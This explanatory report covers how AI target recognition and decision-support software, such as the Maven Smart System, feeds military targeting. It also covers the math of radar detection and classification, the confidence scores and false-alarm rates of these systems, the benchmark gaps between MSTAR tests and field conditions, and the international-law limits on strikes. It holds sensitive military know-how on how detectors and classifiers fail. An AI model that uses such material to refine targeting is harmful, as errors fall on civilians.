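# AI target recognition and decision support in military command: how the systems work, what their use in war shows, and where oversight falls short

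## What target recognition and decision support do in a military command

Automatic target recognition (ATR) is software that finds objects in sensor data, such as drone video or radar images, and assigns each one a military type, such as tank or howitzer. A decision-support system (DSS) is software that gathers information, ranks options or recommends actions for a person who formally decides. Armed forces increasingly combine the two, so a vehicle in a video feed can appear minutes later on a headquarters map with a choice of weapons beside it. The best-documented combined platform is the American Maven Smart System (MSS), which the data company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, reports that the United States used MSS to help strike more than 1,000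 targets in the first 24 hours of its 2026 war with Iran. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) cites reports of comparable software in Israel's campaign in Gaza and in the war between Russia and Ukraine.

Neither ATR nor a DSS attacks anything. The "automatic" in ATR, which some writers replace with "autonomous", refers only to recognition. *Frequently asked questions*, a page on military AI from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once someone has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Such a weapon need not contain any AI. Blanchard and Bruun point out that some people count landmines as autonomous weapons.

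### One vehicle, from the video to the order

If a drone over a front line filmed a heavy lorry under some trees at the edge of a village, American forces would deal with the lorry in six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Soldiers call this sequence the kill chain. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the American manual on choosing and attacking targets, sets out the steps. It places them within the joint targeting cycle, a longer process with six phases that runs from the commander's objectives to the assessment of results. The kill chain belongs to the fifth phase, in which units plan and carry out their missions. Newcomers still learn it at the Joint Targeting School, whose *Joint Targeting Staff Course Syllabus* (2026) gives one hour each to the six steps, the law of war and the estimation of civilian damage. The syllabus lists no lesson on recognition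 software or AI.

The find step begins when a recognition model, running on the video, draws a box around the lorry and labels it a missile launcher. An imagery analyst looks at the box in MSS and accepts or rejects it. Chabrier-Montijo, a targeting officer with the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, describes this routine for satellite images in *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment* (2023). The analysts' verdicts also help the developers improve the model, and the whole staff sees the detections at once. The lorry is now an "emerging target", meaning only that it merits a closer look. The staff may pursue it immediately, hand it to the planners, keep watching, discard it, or enter it on a list of things that nobody may attack.

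To fix the target, the staff point more sensors at it and establish its exact location and what it is. Detection is the claim that something is there, classification the claim that it is of a certain type, and identification the claim that it is a particular object or is hostile. A model can correctly classify an object as a launcher without showing whose it is. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, therefore requires the staff to determine, before anyone shoots, the object's type, whether it is friendly, hostile or neutral and, where possible, what it is about to do. Evidence of allegiance and intent has to come from other sources: radio or radar emissions, electronic identification systems, or the way the vehicle moves. MSS puts these feeds on one map. The staff also estimate how long the target will stay within reach.

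The drone crew and whoever allocates the sensors track the lorry. If they lose it behind a wood, they have to fix its position again and perhaps find it again, because the next lorry to emerge may be a different one.

Most of the people involved join at the target step. In Chabrier-Montijo's corps, a field artillery intelligence officer, who links the intelligence staff to the guns, works with the analysts to check the find against three documents the commander has already approved: a list of the targets most worth attacking, standards for selecting them, and a table showing how to attack each kind of target. The find then goes to Target Workbench, a part of MSS in which the staff rank their targets. Another function of MSS proposes weapons and compares them by distance, fuel and time to strike. The targeting staff calculate the type and number of munitions needed, estimate the harm to civilians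 nearby, and check the restrictions. A legal adviser (a staff judge advocate, in American usage) advises on the law and on the rules of engagement, the orders that set out when a force may open fire, but the commander decides whether to approve the strike.

Approval can come from different levels of command. Under U.S. Air Force doctrine, an air commander with the authority to engage urgent targets may delegate it to the director of the operations centre or to the chief of its combat operations division, while certain sensitive targets need approval from above the commander of the whole theatre. In the case of the lorry, the decision may fall to an officer well down the hierarchy, applying priorities that the commander signed days before. The lawyer's advice may also have been given in advance. When a decision has to be made within minutes, much of that advice is already in the rules of engagement,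 which U.S. Air Force doctrine expects everyone involved to know.

After approval, MSS passes the target to the Advanced Field Artillery Tactical Data System, the army's software for directing its guns and rockets, and a firing unit attacks it. Checks on the lorry's identity continue until the unit fires. Analysts then assess the result, usually from video. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn against recommending a second attack based on this first assessment, though a confirmed miss can justify one.

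Software shortens some steps more than others, and recognition models save the most labour at the find step. The target step can be the longest of the six because it involves so many requirements, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff describe it as requiring a lot of labour and many decisions. Commands speed it up by running checks in parallel. If finding becomes ten times faster but checking does not, either possible targets will queue for checks or staff will have less time to check each one.

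### Planned targets, urgent targets and the no-strike list

For many targets, military staff have days or months to prepare. American doctrine calls this deliberate targeting, and it applies whenever there is time to put the target into a plan or into the air tasking order, the schedule of missions for the coming period. Dynamic targeting deals with targets that appear too late for that. The distinction does not depend on whether a target can move, since planners can schedule attacks on most mobile targets too, according to the U.S. Air Force. A time-sensitive target is one that the commander has singled out for immediate response, because it is fleeting and valuable or because it threatens friendly troops. A bridge can qualify if, for example, the army plans to destroy it at a set hour to trap an enemy column and the column arrives early.

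A planned target moves through a series of lists. Someone nominates it, and analysts fill an electronic folder with intelligence until the target meets the standard for a candidate list. Intelligence agencies may then vet it by checking that it is what the folder says it is. The Joint Chiefs of Staff advise reserving vetting for targets with a high risk of being misidentified or of having both civilian and military uses, because the agencies could not vet every target. A board must validate each target by checking that it serves the commander's aims and that an attack would comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement. Valid targets go on the joint target list, or on a restricted list if there are limits on how to attack them, such as a ban on cluster munitions. The commander then approves a ranked list drawn from these two lists for a given period, with a line marking where the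 aircraft and munitions will probably run out.

The same standard applies to dynamic targeting. Under U.S. Air Force doctrine, the timing of the steps changes but their substance does not. In practice, whether a staff can do in ten minutes what it otherwise does in a week depends a good deal on how much of the work it did in advance.

The no-strike list is the clearest example of work done in advance. It names places that international law or the rules of engagement protect, such as hospitals, schools, embassies and religious sites. The headquarters' intelligence directorate maintains the list, and the staff consult it before every engagement. An attack on a listed object first requires a formal request to remove it from the list. A clinic that opened last month is protected even if nobody has listed it yet, so a search that returns nothing shows only that nobody has recorded a protected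 object at that spot.

### The three legal rules

The lists rest on international humanitarian law (IHL), which governs the conduct of armed conflict. The ICRC says that IHL applies to AI as it does to any other means of warfare, and that humans remain legally responsible for decisions to use force. Three IHL rules matter most for targeting.

Distinction requires an attacker to tell military objectives from civilians and civilian objects, and to direct attacks only at military objectives. An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying it would, in the circumstances at the time, offer a definite military advantage. A camera can often show that an object is a missile launcher, which qualifies by its nature, but it often cannot show that a civilian lorry is carrying ammunition and so qualifies by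 its use. An object's status can also change with its use, so a label that was correct last week may be wrong today. In an example from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, a school becomes a military objective when enemy troops take up position in it and may cease to be one when they leave.

Proportionality forbids an attack on a lawful target if the expected harm to civilians and their property would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates. If our lorry is a launcher and the nearest house has a family in it, this rule decides whether the strike may go ahead. Software can estimate how far the blast will reach and perhaps how many people are inside the house, but weighing their lives against the launcher is a judgement that no recognition model produces.

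Precautions in attack are the steps an attacker must take to spare civilians. The attacker must verify the target, choose the means and timing of the attack carefully, and give a warning where surprise is not essential. If it becomes apparent that the target is not lawful, the attacker must cancel or suspend the attack. This duty affects system design because someone must be able to notice the problem and stop the attack.

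### When the same model becomes part of a weapon

In the headquarters, the recognition model's label for the lorry went to an analyst, and a person approved an attack on that lorry. Engineers could load the same model onto a small attack drone and connect its output to the steering. An operator might then launch the drone with the instruction to hit anything it classifies as a launcher within a given valley during the next half hour. The model would do the same arithmetic on the same pixels, but the drone would be an autonomous weapon system, because nobody would look at the particular lorry before the drone attacked it. The humans would have chosen only a type of object, an area and a period.

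Some existing systems can switch between decision support and autonomous engagement. Blanchard and Bruun give the example of the American Patriot air-defence missile. In manual mode it detects and selects a target and an operator fires, but in "auto-fire" mode it engages by itself. They conclude that whether a system counts as decision support or as an autonomous weapon can depend more on its configuration, its rules of engagement and its place in the command than on its internal workings.

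Mistakes cause harm differently in a weapon than in a decision support system. If the model on an attack drone mistakes a milk tanker for a launcher, the drone strikes the tanker unless something intervenes. If a system at headquarters makes the same error, no one is killed unless a person believes the identification and acts on it. This is the main safety argument for decision support, but it holds only if that person has the time, information and inclination to question the system's output.

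### Why the Pentagon wanted the software

American commanders first turned to AI because they had too much video to review. CSIS reports that during the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, there were always more cameras recording than trained analysts to watch, and some footage went unseen. No public figures exist for the military backlog, but the chief technology officer of the satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of the company's images.

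The information that analysts did extract was held in separate systems. Drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents came in incompatible formats, and staff sometimes carried printouts from one terminal to another. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who was the founding chief of Project Maven, said in 2026 that his people had spent 97 percent of their time assembling data and 3 percent analysing it. His figures are recalled rather than measured, and he led the project meant to fix the problem, but nobody seems to dispute the general picture.

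The handover to the weapons was slow as well. The Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, has described staff moving detections by hand through eight or nine systems before a strike. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), which draws on interviews with the soldiers and contractors involved, describes the older process as manual and prone to error at every stage, from collecting the data to granting permission. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *What is the kill chain* puts Ukraine's old delay between an observer's sighting and the opening of fire at 15 to 20 minutes or more, long enough for a target to drive away.

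The United States responded with Project Maven. Cukor had come to the Pentagon in 2016 and joined a strategy group under Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defence, and he persuaded Work to concentrate on AI. In 2017 Work signed a memo creating the Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team, the project's formal name. General Jack Shanahan directed it and Cukor ran it from day to day, as the journalist Katrina Manson, who has written a book on Maven, recounts in Tech Policy Press' *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*. Cukor had earlier written papers on tying intelligence to operations, and according to Probasco he looked from the start for army partners with the same interest. The project's step from labelling images to assigning weapons therefore followed from his early aims.

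Google was an early technology partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested against its part in military AI. Palantir, which combines data from incompatible sources, joined shortly afterwards and has been the main industrial partner since. "Maven" now names the whole Pentagon programme, which includes the recognition models. MSS is the platform that displays the models' output along with many other feeds, and Manson reports that every American combatant command now uses it. The models and the platform can fail independently. A model may mislabel a lorry, and the platform may show a correctly labelled building with an out-of-date record of who is inside.

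## How software recognises a target in sensor data

Software performs several calculations before it draws a box around a lorry on an analyst's screen and labels it "missile launcher". It first turns the sensor's measurements into an image. A detector picks out small patches that may contain an object, and a classifier assigns a type to each patch. A tracker then links the detections from frame to frame, and a final calculation converts their pixel positions into map coordinates. An error at any step can put a confident label on the wrong object or in the wrong place.

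Detection and classification are separate steps mainly to save computing. Comparing every patch of every image with every type of vehicle would take a prohibitive amount of processing, according to Dudgeon and Lacoss's *An Overview of Automatic Target Recognition*, a 1993 survey from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. Engineers therefore run a simple test over all the data, discard most of it, and run more demanding tests on what is left. Because targets are rare, most of any image is clutter, meaning real things that are not targets, such as trees, barns and buses. The survey distinguishes clutter from noise, which is the sensor's own errors.

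### What each kind of image reveals and hides

A visible-light camera records reflected light, usually sunlight. It gives the finest detail, including colour and markings, and analysts can judge its pictures much as they would any photograph. It doesn't work in darkness or through cloud or smoke, and a net or a canopy of leaves sometimes hides a target from it.

An infrared camera records the heat that objects give off, so it works at night. IEEE's overview *Target recognition* says it is also effective against camouflage, because a vehicle cannot easily suppress its heat. The drawback is that the same vehicle can look different at different times. Dudgeon and Lacoss note that a tank can be hotter or colder than its background, and the contrast may vanish at some hour in between. The image also changes with the season and with whether the vehicle is moving, firing or wet from rain, according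 to *Review of current aided/automatic target acquisition technology for military target acquisition tasks* (Ratches, 2011), a US Army Research Laboratory paper.

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) sends out microwave pulses from a moving aircraft or satellite and records the echoes. A computer combines the echoes from a stretch of the flight path as if one very long antenna had received them. The resulting image can show vehicles from far away, at night and through cloud, but it does not look much like a photograph. Metal corners that send the pulse straight back appear as bright points, smooth surfaces that deflect it appear dark, and tall objects cast a radar shadow.

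Software designed for photographs has trouble with these radar images. The echo depends strongly on the direction of the pulse, so turning a vehicle slightly changes its pattern of points. Kreucher explains in *SAR-ATR Using EO-based Deep Networks* that engineers therefore cannot create realistic extra training images by freely rotating existing ones, as they routinely do with photographs. Pixel values also span four or five powers of ten, and a few very bright points can obscure the rest unless the software compresses the scale first. Even a uniform field looks grainy, because each pixel adds up echoes from many small reflectors, which reinforce or cancel one another. This graininess, called speckle, multiplies the true brightness, so the fluctuations are largest on strongly reflecting metal.

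### Detection at a constant false-alarm rate

The simplest radar detector would flag every pixel brighter than a fixed threshold, but it would fail when the background changed. MathWorks' tutorial *Constant False Alarm Rate (CFAR) Detection* simulates a background one decibel (about 26 percent) stronger than expected, and a fixed threshold produces four times the intended number of false alarms. CFAR detection avoids this by calculating a new threshold for each pixel, or cell, from the cells around it.

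The detector skips the cell's immediate neighbours, called guard cells, because a large target may extend into them. It averages the power in N reference cells further out and multiplies that average by a factor α to get a threshold. If the cell's power exceeds the threshold, the detector flags it. The engineer sets α so that an empty cell exceeds the threshold with a chosen false-alarm probability, P_fa.

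Suppose that clutter power follows an exponential distribution with mean μ, a reasonable model for coarse radar images. An empty cell then exceeds a threshold T with probability e^(−T/μ). An engineer who knew μ could set the threshold at 13.8μ and expect one false alarm per million cells. In practice μ is unknown, and an average over N cells will sometimes be too low by chance. Allowing for that variation gives the result that Weinberg (2017) sets out in *An Introduction to Radar Sliding Window Detectors*, a text from Australia's defence science agency:

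P_fa = (1 + α/N)^(−N), and therefore α = N(P_fa^(−1/N) − 1).

The mean μ has dropped out, so the false-alarm rate is the same over dim grass as over bright scrub.

With 16 reference cells and a P_fa of one in a million, α is 16 × (10^(6/16) − 1), or about 21.9, so the detector flags a cell only if it is almost 22 times as strong as its surroundings. If the background were known exactly instead of estimated, α would be 13.8, so estimating it makes the detector miss targets whose echoes fall between the two thresholds. Doubling the reference cells to 32 lowers α to 17.3, but a wider window is more likely to include a different kind of ground.

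A million empty cells then give about one false alarm on average. *The Automatic Target-Recognition System in SAIP* (Novak, Owirka and colleagues, 1997) describes an American system for sifting radar images, built in expectation of drones such as the Global Hawk. Its radar was to cover 140,000 square kilometres a day at a resolution of one metre. That makes 140 billion cells a day, which would produce about 140,000 false alarms at a rate of one in a million.

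The formula also holds only when its assumptions do, and Weinberg describes several ways they fail. If lorries park close together, each puts a strong echo into the others' reference cells and raises the threshold, so the detector can miss some of them. Some detectors therefore rank the reference cells by strength and use one of the ranked values instead of the average. This reduces the loss in detection performance when a strong neighbour is present, but slightly increases it when there is none. As the window moves from a field into a town, the false-alarm rate falls below the design value while bright ground fills part of the window, then jumps above it once the tested cell is on bright ground. At finer resolution, very strong echoes from the sea are much more common than the exponential model predicts, so a detector designed for that model no longer maintains its intended false-alarm rate.

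For video, developers now mostly use neural networks that draw boxes around possible targets and classify them in a single pass. There is no comparable formula for these networks' false-alarm rate, so developers measure it on test footage. The measured rate applies to new footage only to the extent that it resembles the test footage.

### From a bright patch to a type of vehicle

A radar detector passes on anything that reflects strongly, including sheds and fences. The system that Novak and colleagues tested had two further stages to filter these out. A discriminator measured simple properties of each patch, such as its diameter and texture, and discarded patches unlike any vehicle. A classifier then compared the remaining patches with stored images of ten vehicle types.

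The researchers tested the whole chain on 1,528 vehicle images and 30 square kilometres of countryside without targets. The detector found 95 percent of the vehicles, along with 905 false objects. The discriminator reduced the false objects to 30 but kept only 90 percent of the vehicles. The classifier left three false objects and about 80 percent of the vehicles. Each stage that removed false objects also removed some real vehicles, which later stages could not recover.

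The classifier worked by template matching. For each type of vehicle it held 72 templates, one for every five degrees of rotation, each an average radar image of the vehicle from that angle. The software laid the new patch over a template, averaged the squared differences between their pixels, then shifted the patch slightly and repeated the calculation. It assigned the patch the vehicle type of the template with the smallest error, or labelled it "unknown" if no template matched well. An analyst could view the patch and the best-matching template side by side, which is an advantage of the method.

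Its weakness is that vehicles in service differ from the averaged templates, because turrets turn, guns rise and crews tie equipment to the hull. The software labelled a T-72 tank with fuel drums on the back "unknown" in 39 of 255 images, even at the finest resolution. Covering only twelve turret positions would increase the number of templates per tank from 72 to 864.

A neural network replaces the stored images with layers of adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, the software feeds in a labelled image, compares the network's output with the label, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. After many thousands of repetitions, early layers usually respond to edges and bright points, and later layers to combinations of them, so nobody has to specify what a T-72 looks like. Kreucher found that networks designed for photographs can also work fairly well on radar images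 if engineers adapt the brightness scale and the training images to radar.

The network will use any feature that separates the types in its training set, whether or not it belongs to the vehicle. The standard public collection of military radar images is the American MSTAR set from the 1990s. Its makers imaged the vehicles in a single kind of scene, and each type is closely associated with the spot where it stood. A network can therefore score well on MSTAR partly by recognising the ground.

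### Pretrained models for radar images

Labelled radar images are scarce because few people can interpret them and armed forces classify much of what they hold. Pretraining addresses part of this shortage by having a network learn first from unlabelled images, after which it needs only a small number of labelled ones. Li, Yang and colleagues, most of them at China's National University of Defense Technology, built what they describe in *SARATR-X* (2024) as the first such "foundation model" for radar targets. They took a network already trained on ordinary photographs and trained it further on about 186,600 radar images of vehicles, ships, aircraft and other objects from 14 public collections. The training software hid parts of each image, and the network had to predict something about the hidden parts from the rest. This requires no labels because the image itself contains the answers.

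The difficult choice is what the network should predict. With photographs, developers often train the network to predict the missing pixels. This works poorly on radar images because of speckle, as Li, Song and colleagues (2026) show in *SARATR-X-v2*, a paper on the model's successor. They write each measured pixel as the true brightness s multiplied by a random factor with an average of one. Even a network that predicted s perfectly would have an average squared error of s² times the variance of that factor. In an unsmoothed radar image the variance is one, so the average squared error is s². Training then pushes the network towards memorising speckle that will be different the next time the radar passes over.

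SARATR-X predicts edges instead. For each pixel, the software divides the average brightness on one side by the average on the opposite side and takes the logarithm. Doubling the brightness of both sides leaves the ratio unchanged, and the averaging smooths out much of the speckle. In a trial with five labelled examples of each of 25 types of vehicle, ship and aircraft, this change raised accuracy from 64.9 to 76.0 percent.

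Developers use such a pretrained model as a feature extractor, which turns each image into a list of numbers. A small added component, the task head, then learns from labelled examples to identify vehicles from those numbers. *On the Status of Foundation Models for SAR Imagery* (Inkawhich, 2025), a US Air Force Research Laboratory study, compared 16 extractors in this role. DINOv2, a leading model for ordinary photographs, was almost useless on radar. When the training images were simulated and the test images were real, it grouped them by whether they were simulated rather than by vehicle.

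Inkawhich then trained DINOv2 further on about 110,000 unlabelled radar images. With the extractor's weights frozen and the simplest possible task head, it averaged 61.6 percent accuracy over ten tests, against about 44 percent for SARATR-X. When Inkawhich retrained all the weights for each test, the two models were nearly equal, at 74.4 and 75.1 percent. The radar-trained DINOv2 is thus the better choice mainly for users who cannot retrain the extractor. Adding some 68,000 unlabelled images from the collection used for seven of the ten tests helped more than either design, raising the frozen model's accuracy to 79.6 percent.

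The models of 2026 differ mostly in their training task. SARATR-X-v2 trains on about 320,000 images and predicts structure at six scales, from 3 to 35 pixels across, with the weight of each scale set during training. It came first on 10 of 12 benchmarks. *SAMBA* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) uses the physics of radar scattering to help choose which parts of an image to hide, and its network design needs less computing. The newest, *XuanJian-DINOSAR* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), starts from DINOv2 and trains on more than 360,000 radar images. It adds artificial speckle to one copy of an image and penalises the network wherever its features differ from those of a cleaner copy.

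All these collections hold fewer than a million images, while the largest photographic models train on billions. The data is also public, and the newer vehicle images show mostly cars, buses and lorries. Pretraining reduces the number of labels a developer needs, but it cannot teach a model what a particular launcher looks like if no image in the collection shows it.

### Following the object and placing it on the map

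In video, a tracker uses each object's recent position and speed to predict where it will be in the next frame. It then matches the new detections to those predictions and corrects its estimates. If two similar lorries pass close to each other, or one drives behind a barn, the tracker may swap their identities, and the staff will then attribute everything they have learned about one lorry to the other.

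Tracking can also filter out false alarms caused by chance fluctuations, which rarely last. The benefit is limited because a classifier's errors in successive frames are far from independent. If they were independent, a classifier that wrongly flagged 2 percent of harmless objects in each frame would flag only eight in a million three times in a row. But a milk tanker that resembles a launcher in one frame will still resemble it a thirtieth of a second later, so three matching labels add little to the first. A view from another side, or from another kind of sensor, adds much more evidence.

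Geolocation turns a pixel into coordinates. For a camera, the software takes the aircraft's position and the direction of the lens, draws a line through the pixel, and calculates where the line meets a model of the terrain. At a distance of five kilometres, a pointing error of a tenth of a degree moves the result about nine metres sideways. If the camera looks down at 30 degrees, the same error in its vertical angle moves the result about 17 metres towards or away from the aircraft, which may be enough to place a lorry's coordinates on a nearby house.

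Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) can show a moving vehicle in the wrong place. It locates objects partly by the frequency shift that the aircraft's motion gives to the echo, and a moving vehicle adds a shift of its own. If an aircraft is flying at 200 metres per second and a lorry 20 kilometres away is moving towards the radar at 5 metres per second, the image will show the lorry about 500 metres from its true position, possibly in a field beside the road.

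The analyst sees very little of this processing. In the 1990s system, the screen showed the image patch, a target type, a confidence value and the best-matching templates. Novak and colleagues expected two analysts and a supervisor to report within five minutes using the system, compared with the thirty minutes that seven analysts and a supervisor had needed before. A neural network normally supplies a box, a label and a score, but no template for the analyst to compare with the image.

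### What the confidence score means

Many classifiers produce a raw number for each type of object they are trained to recognise, then convert these numbers into percentages that add up to 100. The usual conversion, called softmax, raises e to the power of each number and divides each result by their total. If the raw numbers are 5 for a launcher, 2 for a tank and 1 for a howitzer, the launcher gets 94 percent. The confidence score on the screen is usually one of these percentages, and the threshold is the score below which the software shows nothing.

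A model is calibrated if its scores match how often its labels are correct, so that labels scored at 94 percent are right 94 times in 100. A model may not be calibrated, so testers check by sorting its outputs into bands by score and finding the gap in each band between the average score and the share of correct labels. They then average the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more outputs. *MSP-Net* (2025), a paper on a radar classifier, reports a calibration error below 0.02 by this kind of measure, which means the scores were on average within two percentage points of the share of correct labels. The training and test images both came from the MSTAR family. A model that is well calibrated on such images may be badly overconfident in another country, in snow or with another radar, and the score alone would not reveal this.

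Objects of a type the model wasn't trained on are a worse problem. Softmax depends only on the differences between the raw numbers. If a milk tanker produces −5 for launcher, −8 for tank and −9 for howitzer, all poor matches, the launcher still gets 94 percent, because the shares must add up to 100 and "milk tanker" is not among the options.

Template matching can also mistake an unfamiliar vehicle for a known one, even with an "unknown" category. Novak and colleagues tested their classifier on an HMMWV, a light four-wheeled military vehicle for which it had no template. At a resolution of 30 centimetres, it returned "unknown" for 187 of the 244 images. At one metre, it returned "unknown" for only 22 images and labelled 145 as the M113, a tracked armoured carrier.

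Developers can add a category for objects that fit none of the others, or have the software reject images whose features lie far from all the training examples. Each method needs its own threshold. A strict threshold correctly rejects a milk tanker, but it also rejects a T-72 tank carrying fuel drums that didn't appear in the training images.

### Why most detections can be wrong

Even an accurate classifier can produce mostly false detections if targets are rare. In an area with 10,000 objects, 100 of them launchers, the software might detect 90 percent of the launchers and wrongly flag 2 percent of everything else. It would then flag 90 launchers and 198 of the 9,900 other objects. Of these 288 detections, 90 would be correct, a precision of about 31 percent.

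In a quieter district with 10 launchers among 10,000 objects, the same software will find 9 of the launchers and wrongly flag about 200 other objects. Its precision falls to about 4 percent, although its detection and false-alarm rates have not changed. In a laboratory test where half of the images show launchers, its precision would be 98 percent. Calibration also gets worse, because a score that matched the odds in a balanced test set will be far too high where launchers are rare. Commanders who are given an accuracy figure should therefore ask how common targets were in the test.

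Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. The middle row below is the example just given, and the other two rows are invented but plausible settings for the same 10,000 objects.

| Threshold | Launchers found | Launchers missed | False detections | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (98% detected, 10% of others flagged) | 98 | 2 | 990 | 9% |
| Middle (90% detected, 2% of others flagged) | 90 | 10 | 198 | 31% |
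| High (70% detected, 0.2% of others flagged) | 70 | 30 | 20 | 78% |

If an analyst spends two minutes on each box, the low threshold creates 36 hours of work and the high threshold creates three. Engineers plot all the possible thresholds as a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, with detections on one axis and false alarms on the other. Ratches warns that each curve is valid only for the algorithm, scene, training set and test set that produced it. Which threshold to use depends on how the commander weighs a missed launcher against wasted hours and the danger that a false detection passes review.

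When the detection threshold is high, the objects that the software still mistakes for a launcher are those that most resemble one, such as mobile cranes, fuel tankers and lorries carrying pipes. Raising the threshold therefore shortens the analyst's list but leaves the errors that are hardest to spot.

### From the type of an object to its lawfulness as a target

Even a correct label may not settle how the law treats an object. A classifier computes its output from the image alone, so two identical images always receive the same label. The law may treat the objects in them differently because of their ownership or use, which the image often does not show. A civilian lorry, for example, may be carrying ammunition that is out of sight. A sharper camera or a larger training set does not help in such cases.

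Sometimes a marking that protects a vehicle from attack is visible to only one kind of sensor. A red cross painted on the roof of an ambulance is clear in a colour photograph but practically invisible in a radar image, because paint hardly alters the echo. If the ambulance is built on the chassis of an army lorry, the software may label it an army lorry, which accurately describes the vehicle but does not justify attacking it.

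People are even harder to recognise. Ratches wrote in 2011 that detecting a person might once have been enough, but soldiers now had to establish whether that person was hostile. He counted identifying intent among the most difficult tasks in the field. A camera may show a rifle without showing whether the person holding it is a fighter, a policeman or a farmer guarding animals. A uniform does not establish hostility either, because a soldier who is trying to surrender still wears one.

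A label can imply more than the software has recognised. Developers choose the names of the types, and if they call one "enemy launcher", the word "enemy" will appear on the screen without any evidence of the launcher's allegiance. Even if they trained a network on images that lawyers had marked as lawful or unlawful targets, its score for a new image would measure how much the object looks like those earlier examples, not how anyone is using it now.

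## Recognition accuracy on benchmarks and in the field

Software that classifies vehicles in radar images has for years scored close to 99 percent on the standard public test. The best-known accuracy figure for the American military's recognition models, which work mainly on drone and satellite images, is about 60 percent. The two figures are not directly comparable because the sensors and tasks differ, but the test images are also much easier to classify than those recorded over a battlefield.

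### Ten vehicles on clean grass

The test uses MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition), a set of radar images that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, released in the 1990s. It holds 14,557 images of ten vehicles, including an army lorry and a bulldozer. Most of the vehicles are Soviet designs, such as the T-72 tank. More than half of the studies in the field still rely on MSTAR, according to *ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025).

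Each MSTAR image is a chip, a small square cut from a larger radar picture and centred on one vehicle. Someone has already found the target, so the network only has to classify it. The vehicles stand on flat grass, with no trees, walls or other vehicles near them. Milligan (2026), in *On the Utility and Limitations of the MSTAR Dataset*, concludes that the centred targets, fixed chip size and sparse clutter make the problem artificially easy.

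In the usual test, developers train on images taken with the radar looking down at 17 degrees and test on images taken at 15 degrees. The two sets are nearly alike, and most of the public images show the same ground because they were taken at one location. Every test image also shows one of the ten vehicle types in the training set, whereas a drone over a village films milk tankers, tractors and vans that the network was never trained on. A score of 99 percent means that a network can tell ten familiar vehicle types apart under almost the same conditions as in training.

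Researchers have devised more than 50 variations on the test, many meant to make it harder. Liu and colleagues report that many methods now do about as well as they can even when the viewing angle or the version of the vehicle changes. That is progress since 1997, when fuel drums on a T-72 could make the template classifier of Novak and colleagues fail. But the modified vehicles still stand on open grass. Some of the other variations are artificial. Researchers imitate a half-hidden vehicle by blanking out part of the image, but a tree affects a radar echo differently.

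### New angles and new ground

Liu and colleagues spent nearly two years building a replacement for MSTAR. They flew a radar on a drone over 40 types of civilian vehicle in a city, a factory, woodland, sand and bare soil, and collected 194,324 images at four downward angles. They placed the vehicles off-centre in the chips. Then they trained ten classifiers several times, each time leaving one kind of condition out of the training images and testing on it. The table gives the best result of the ten and the result for SARATR-X, the pretrained radar model described in the previous section.

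| What changed between training and test | Best classifier | SARATR-X |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random split of the images) | 96.4% | 96.4% |
| Radar frequency band | 89.2% | 89.2% |
| Polarisation (the direction in which the radar waves vibrate) | 84.6% | 84.6% |
| Downward angle, from 15 degrees to 30, 45 and 60 | 43.1% | 39.9% |
| Background, from open ground to city, factory and woodland | 33.6% | 19.5% |
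| Side of the vehicle facing the radar | 29.0% | 26.4% |

Changing the sensor settings reduced accuracy fairly little, but changing the angle or background ruined it. In the woodland part of the background test, SARATR-X was right 2.7 percent of the time, compared with 2.5 percent for random guessing among 40 types.

Geometry explains much of the loss of accuracy at steeper angles. A lorry three metres high casts a radar shadow about 11 metres long when the radar looks down at 15 degrees, and less than two metres long at 60 degrees. The angle also changes which parts of the lorry reflect the pulse. In woodland, echoes from nearby trees overlap the vehicle's own, and in the factory the buildings' shadows sometimes hide it.

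The ranking of the classifiers changed too. A network called HDANet ranked first on unfamiliar backgrounds but only fifth when test conditions matched those in training, so a buyer who chose by the ordinary benchmark score would have passed it over. Its developers had trained it to separate the vehicle from its surroundings as well as to identify it, which probably made it rely less on the background.

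Two features of the experiment may exaggerate the drop in accuracy that a military user would see. The 40 types include small cars of similar size from different makers, and staff who only need to tell a car from a lorry would see fewer errors. The harder tests also left fewer images for training, about 19,600 in the background test compared with 68,000 in the random split. The smaller training set can explain only part of the drop, because in a separate trial with about 18,000 training images and 50 types, the best classifier reached 85.2 percent under matched conditions.

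Software that had to both find and name the vehicles did no better. On a scale combining both tasks, the best score fell from 95.5 to 37.2 when the background changed. Liu and colleagues write that they have found no good way to handle changes in scene and angle. Milligan reports that in early experiments on the same images, even modest shifts and rotations of the vehicle substantially reduced accuracy.

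### The Air Force model that was 90 percent confident

An experimental American military recognition program failed in much the same way in 2021. Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior intelligence officer in the US Air Force, described the failure to the news site Defense One, which published the story as *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. The program's developers first gave it images of one surface-to-surface missile seen at an angle, then data from another sensor used to look for several missiles from almost directly above. The program was right about 25 percent of the time, although its confidence was 90 percent.

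If the 90 percent was an average over all its answers, the wrong answers would have had an average confidence of about 87 percent even if every correct answer had a confidence of 100 percent. Hiding the low-confidence answers would therefore have removed few of the mistakes.

The sensor and the number of missiles changed along with the viewing angle, so the case does not prove that models fail at new angles, though people often cite it as proof. The article also does not give the number of images. The program was only being tested, but Air Force Times later wrote that it had scored 25 percent "in real conditions", which suggests that the Air Force had used it on operations.

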